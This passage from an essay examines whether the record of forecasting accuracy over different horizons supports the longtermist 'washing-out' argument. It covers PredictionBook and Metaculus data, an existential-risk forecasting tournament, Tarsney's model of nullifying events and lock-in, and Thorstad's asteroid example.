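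Public forecasting websites offer much larger samples, but they mix very different questions. In *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons* (2021), Charles Dillon analysed about 47,500 forecasts from PredictionBook. Longer-range forecasts were more accurate, with an average Brier score of 0.162 for forecasts of up to three years, 0.149 for three to five years and 0.140 beyond five years. On Metaculus, where Dillon had data from 798 questions, the score worsened slightly with range, from 0.151 for less than a year to 0.167 for one to two years and 0.169 beyond that.

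The most likely explanation for the PredictionBook result is that people choose easier questions when they look further ahead. In *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, the pseudonymous writer niplav found almost no correlation between horizon and Brier score across all forecasts on either site. But among forecasts on the same question, later ones were generally more accurate. This supports a limited form of premise 1, that people usually know more about a particular event as it approaches, but it doesn't show how quickly that knowledge declines as the horizon lengthens. niplav's estimates of the horizon at which forecasts become no better than random ranged from less than a day to more than 10²⁰ years, depending on the data, the comparison and the type of curve fitted.

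### Can short-range accuracy identify good long-range forecasters?

If nobody can wait a century for results, one alternative is to find people who forecast well over a few years and trust their views on the long run. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 offered a way to check whether this would help. In it, 169 superforecasters and subject experts forecast threats such as nuclear war, pandemics and AI, over periods from a few years to the end of the century. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025) that the experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI in the long run, and that four months of discussion barely changed either group's views.

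By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and that both groups clearly beat educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat the simple methods of assuming no change or extending the current trend. Both groups also underestimated progress in AI. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025.

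Forecasters' accuracy on these questions had correlations close to zero with their forecasts of the long-term risks, and none was statistically significant. The short-range results therefore could not settle the dispute between the optimists and the pessimists. Skill over three years may be a poor guide to skill over 80 years. Alternatively, 38 questions, many of them about slow-moving trends, may be too few to tell skilled forecasters from lucky ones.

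The last main forecasts from Tetlock's 2005 project resolve by 2026. The project included 25-year forecasts of carbon dioxide emissions per person in 25 countries, a very different subject from nuclear weapons and national borders. The tournament's next large set of questions resolves in 2030, when the forecasts will be about eight years old.

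## What forecasting evidence shows about the effects of actions, with and without lock-in

Almost all the forecasts in these studies are event forecasts, which predict what will happen. Someone choosing what to do needs an effect forecast, which predicts the difference an action will make compared with not taking it. Premise 2 (effects become unpredictable) follows from premise 1 (accuracy falls with the horizon) only if effects get harder to predict whenever events do, which is true only in some cases.

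### Why effects can be harder to predict than events

A forecaster who in 1997 gave Pakistan a 75% chance of testing a nuclear weapon within 25 years would have scored well, because Pakistan tested one in 1998. But a diplomat in 1997 would have wanted to know how much that chance would fall under tougher sanctions. Nobody can score an answer to that question, because nobody saw what would have happened under tougher sanctions. Tarsney (2019), in the talk *Can we predictably improve the far future?*, notes that historians cannot run randomised trials on the course of history. In the discussion afterwards, the host mentioned that Tetlock's team had studied counterfactual forecasts with the strategy game *Civilization*, where researchers can replay history with one decision changed.

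Policy questions call for conditional forecasts, such as "if we do this, that will happen". In *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes*, a commentary on Tetlock's 25-year study, Poast doubts that forecasters should be scored on yes-or-no questions about events. His example is John Mearsheimer's 1990 prediction that Europe would return to large-scale war. Mearsheimer's first footnote made the prediction conditional on NATO dissolving, and NATO expanded instead. Poast concludes that the forecast was "actually quite accurate", but it would be safer to call it untested because its condition was never met.

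Even a correct conditional forecast may not reveal an effect. For example, quarrels among NATO's members would make its dissolution more likely, and might also cause a war that NATO's survival would not have prevented.

### Why effects can be easier to predict than events

Much of what makes the future uncertain will happen whether or not someone takes a given action, so it cancels when we compare the future with the action to the future without it. Suppose the outcomes with and without the action each have variance v, and the correlation between them is ρ (1 if they move together exactly, 0 if they are unrelated). The effect of the action is the difference between the two outcomes, and its variance is 2v(1 − ρ). The effect is therefore less uncertain than either outcome if ρ is above one half, and more uncertain if ρ is below one half.

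Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, gives an extreme example in which a society's moral values get one step better or one step worse each year, with equal probability. A forecast of those values is typically off by about 10 steps after 100 years and 100 steps after 10,000 years. But if someone improves the values by one step today, and the same later changes happen either way, they will be exactly one step better in every future year than they would have been otherwise.

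In reality, the action would probably alter the later changes too. The actual effect would then be unpredictable, but its expected value would still be one step, because the altered changes are as likely to be good as bad. Unpredictable effects cancel each other, as in premise 3, but they don't cancel a predictable effect.

The effect would fade if something pulled the society back towards a norm, as Hiroshima's population returned to its earlier path. If the pull closed 2% of the gap each year, only 13% of the improvement would remain after a century. Forecast errors would level off, because the pull would keep the society close to the norm. Without the pull, the errors would keep growing. So in this example, effects last longer when the society is harder to forecast, and rising forecast errors alone cannot show that effects wash out.

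### Scored forecasts of effects

Randomised trials let us score forecasts of a programme's effects, because the people who did not receive the programme show roughly what would have happened without it. In Rethink Priorities' *Uncertainty over time and Bayesian updating*, David Bernard used statistical forecasts of trials' long-run results to estimate a model much like Webb's. The forecast error grew gradually with the horizon.

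On Bernard's preferred estimate, a forecast of an effect 561 years away should keep 10% of its weight. This sets *a* in Webb's formula to about 0.016, which means a forecast loses half its weight at about 62 years. The two options in Webb's comparison break even when that halving time is about 71 years, so the near-term option would win narrowly, with about 4,690 units against 4,360.

The result depends heavily on the shape of the curve. A forecast falls to 10% of its face value after 68 years if the growth in error speeds up with the horizon, but after about 13,300 years if it slows down. No trial has lasted long enough to show which is right. Trials also usually track the people who took part, so they miss most effects on politics or later generations. Still, this evidence bears more directly on the washing-out argument than any record of event forecasts does, and it doesn't show effects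 becoming unpredictable within a few years.

Similar evidence on human judgment is scarce. The Manifund funding proposal *I will pay 30 superforecasters to make forecasts of long-run treatment effects* notes that most forecasting research covers what the world will look like, not what effects actions will have. The proposed study would test how quickly forecasts of effects become less accurate at longer horizons, and when superforecasters beat subject experts.

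Bernard and Eva Vivalt also wrote a chapter on the prospects of forecasting the far future in *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad. According to *Bridging Data and Humanity*, an entry in an essay competition about the book, they argue that forecasting decades or centuries ahead is difficult for many reasons, including nonlinear dynamics and incomplete data. These difficulties can affect forecasts of events and forecasts of the effects of actions to different degrees.

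### How critics use the record

Tarsney introduces the case against longtermism by citing Tetlock's 2005 book and evidence that forecasts become less accurate at longer horizons. He adds that small changes can have large consequences in complex systems, and that there are hardly any historical examples of people foreseeing the effects of their actions centuries ahead, though he allows that founders of family dynasties may be an exception. But he also notes that experts in Tetlock's data remained significantly more accurate than chance, and that nobody has a data set of forecasts with horizons of more than a century. He uses the record to motivate a question that he then tries to answer with a model.

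Thorstad relies more heavily on the track record, which is the first of his three reasons for pessimism about forecasting long-run value. He fairly describes it as mixed at 20 to 30 years and almost non-existent beyond that. He also says that accuracy may decline quite rapidly over centuries, but the studies he cites cannot support that. Most old forecasts were too vague to score, and in Tetlock's 25-year study accuracy declined gently on one topic and steeply on the other. Concluding from a missing record that effects wash out also requires Thorstad's other assumption, that someone without evidence should expect good and bad effects equally.

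He also points out that very few economists and risk analysts will make forecasts over centuries. Those who decline blame missing data, a lack of suitable models and the unpredictability of the systems involved. Their reluctance is some evidence, but it partly repeats the first reason, since practitioners know the same track record. Professional norms may also explain it. In *Summary thread essays on longtermism chapters*, Shakked Noy argues that academic economics rewards methods too strict for speculative long-run research. And some analysts who refuse to estimate the probability of a distant danger still plan for it. An engineer who doesn't know how likely a flood is can still recommend a higher sea wall, because the engineer is fairly sure the wall would help if one came.

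Thorstad's third reason is that value has many dimensions. A charity can predict how many malaria deaths its bed nets will directly prevent, but the nets also affect population size, economic growth and government services. This objection concerns the effects of actions, and it identifies a gap in the forecasting record, since researchers usually score forecasts of a single quantity. But if the nets will save 100 lives and their other effects are equally likely to be good or bad, the expected value is still that of saving 100 lives. The objection is strongest against claims that ordinary actions have large long-run benefits, because those benefits usually depend on the dimensions nobody can predict.

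### The reply from lock-in

Greaves and MacAskill reply by pointing to lock-in. As Tarsney explains in his talk, if an event 50 years from now will determine what the world is like in a million years, someone who can influence that event needs to forecast only about 50 years ahead. That is twice the longest horizon in Tetlock's study, but much closer to that horizon than a million years is.

Several things still need predicting:

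1. The danger or opportunity is near enough for people to influence it now.
2. The action changes the probability of entering the lasting state.
3. The state would last, and the world would not have entered it soon anyway.
4. The state is better or worse than the alternative.

The forecasting studies mainly provide evidence about the first. Proliferation specialists' success in ranking countries suggests that people can foresee some political dangers over a decade or so. The studies provide much less evidence about unprecedented catastrophes, as the nuclear war forecasts showed. The second is a forecast of an action's effect, so only the trials bear on it, and none has tested a way of preventing extinction. The third concerns periods far longer than anyone has studied, and the fourth is partly a moral question.

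Thorstad concedes that one real case may meet all four conditions. Since the 1990s, the Space Guard Survey, which the US Congress funded, has mapped about 95% of near-Earth asteroids wider than a kilometre, for $70 million. Astronomers have a good record of long-range prediction, so they can say which asteroids threaten the Earth in the next century. If they found one in time, people might be able to deflect it or prepare. Extinction would be permanent, and many philosophers are cautiously optimistic that humanity's survival would be good. Others worry that deflection technology could be more dangerous than the asteroids.

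The case is weaker than Thorstad claims, because his estimate of about $7 per expected life saved leaves out the chance of such an impact, which he takes as about 1 in 6,000 per century. He supposes that an undetected impact would have a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction, and he uses a low estimate of 10 trillion future lives. Multiplying all three figures gives only about 1,700 expected lives saved, or $42,000 each, even if detection always prevents extinction.

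With 100 trillion future lives, the cost per life falls to about $4,200, similar to the several thousand dollars it takes the best short-term charities to save a life. It falls much further on larger population estimates. In their asteroid example, Greaves and colleagues assume a one-in-a-million chance per century that an extinction-level asteroid hits the Earth. The survey would then indeed cost $7 per life with 10 trillion future people. So even for the danger that scientists can predict best, estimates of the extinction risk differ by a factor of 6,000. Orbits are predictable, but the survey's cost per life saved also depends on whether an impact would kill everyone and how many people would otherwise live.

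Thorstad thinks other dangers, such as engineered pandemics, fare worse, because there is less evidence about them and attempts to reduce them can backfire.

### When later events undo the difference

The lock-in reply requires the state to last, but not forever. Tarsney models a choice between spending $1 million on public health and spending it on reducing the risk of extinction. He estimates that the health spending would produce 10,000 years of healthy life. The other option raises the probability that civilisation exists in 1,000 years by a tiny amount, p. After that, "nullifying events", which stop the original action from making a difference, occur at an average rate of r per year. A later catastrophe could end the civilisation that the spending saved, or a new civilisation could arise and fill the gap that extinction would have left.

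If people stay on Earth, the expected value of reducing the risk is

EV = p × v × ∫ e^(−rt) dt,

where v is the value of civilisation per year, t is the number of years after the 1,000-year mark, and e^(−rt) is the probability that no nullifying event has happened by then. The integral runs until the Earth becomes uninhabitable, which Tarsney puts at 500 million years. Unless r is extremely small, the result is close to pv/r, so halving the rate doubles the value. In a second version, people settle other stars and v grows roughly with the cube of time.

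Tarsney sets p at 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. He assumes that humanity could raise its chance of survival by at least one percentage point if it spent the next thousand years working on nothing else, and that $1 million buys a proportional share of that effort. The table gives the value of reducing extinction risk as a multiple of the value of the health spending.

| Average time between nullifying events | People stay on Earth | People settle other stars |
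|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 0.000012 | 0.00034 |
| 10,000 years | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 100,000 years | 0.0012 | about 33,000 |
| 1 million years | 0.012 | about 47 million |

With space settlement, reducing extinction risk becomes the better option when r falls below about 0.000135 a year, or one event every 7,400 years. If people stay on Earth, r must fall below about 0.000000012 a year, or one event every 83 million years. This threshold looks very demanding partly because Tarsney chose low values for the other numbers. If p were 10⁻¹⁰ and the Earth supported 100 times as much value as today, the threshold would be 0.006 a year.

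Nobody knows r, so Tarsney also averages over the possibilities. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that people settle the stars and, if they do, a one-in-a-thousand chance that nullifying events are at least a million years apart. That one-in-a-million chance is enough to make the long-term option about 47 times better. Tarsney concludes that the challenge is serious but "not fatal to the longtermist thesis", at least for people willing to base their decisions on tiny probabilities of enormous benefits. He thinks a real worry remains for others.

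The forecasting record hardly matters to this calculation, because the model doesn't require a forecast of what civilisation will be like in a million years. It does require knowing whether the action makes survival more or less likely. Because p is the net change in the probability of survival, the result can hold even if most of the expected good cancels out. But if all of it cancelled out, p would be zero and persistence would make no difference. Tarsney assumes that p is positive, so his model is a reply to the worry that later events will undo an action's effects, but not to the objection that we can't tell whether the action helps.

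Ordinary political arrangements would probably not last long enough. The border changes in Tetlock's study imply a rate of change of about 0.01 a year, nearly 80 times Tarsney's threshold for a future with space settlement. Tetlock asked about borders that seemed open to change, so the rate for all borders must be lower. But Tarsney expects reforms of institutions and values to be easier to undo than extinction.

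William MacAskill argues in his 2025 essay on persistent path-dependence that the future may differ from the past in this respect, because advanced AI could enforce institutions for a very long time. Greaves and colleagues suggest this might work partly because people or machines can copy an AI system's code, so the system can outlast any particular computer. Tarsney is more cautious in his talk, saying that even a very powerful AI's goals might drift. Error-correcting codes might prevent this, he says, but models of lock-in over trillions of years could be missing something fundamental. Forecasters' accuracy over 25 years cannot settle this dispute, which is about how such systems would work.

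Schwitzgebel's finite versions of the washout argument concern effects a billion years away and don't rest on track records either. He argues that we cannot tell which present actions would be good for people so far ahead, and that the chance of making a difference would be negligible anyway. Even if humanity became very safe after 10,000 years, with only a 1% chance per million years of losing the benefit, the chance of keeping it for a billion years would be about 0.004%. But longtermists don't need effects to last that long, since in Tarsney's model with space settlement and a nullifying event every 100,000 years, 99% of the value comes within about a million years. Schwitzgebel accepts tentative reasoning about the next thousand years.

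### Predictable effects without lock-in

Faster progress might have a lasting effect without lock-in. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord treats the value of the future as the area under a curve of humanity's value over time. If someone advances progress by a year, humanity might reach every later milestone a year sooner.

Suppose humanity's value is 1 unit this year and 10 units a year at the end of its history. If the end date is fixed, advancing progress by a year in effect replaces a year worth 1 with a year worth 10, a gain of 9. The gain is the same whether humanity lasts a thousand years or a million, which is why Ord thinks advancing progress is unlikely to be as valuable as preventing extinction. If progress also brings the end forward by a year, humanity loses a year worth 1. Someone who wants to speed up progress therefore has to predict what will end human history.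 Faster invention would not make the Sun burn out sooner, but it might bring forward a catastrophe caused by new technology.

Slow-moving trends are another possibility, since Treisman argues that steady causes can be easier to forecast over decades than over a single year. But a predictable trend is useful only if people can change it, and Tarsney suspects that the features that make a problem worth working on also make it unpredictable. For example, we can predict that our region of the universe will still contain more than a million galaxies in a million years, because nobody can change that. Initials carved deep into a rock in an empty field may last a thousand years if no one cares enough to remove them. Asteroids are a partial exception, because their orbits are predictable, an impact could matter enormously, and people might be able to prevent one. Nobody has tested how general the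 pattern is.

Tarsney also considers actions that would help in many possible futures, such as saving money for altruists who will know more than we do. This avoids having to predict what the world will need in 300 years. But the donor still has to predict that nobody will seize the fund and that it will end up with people who use it well.
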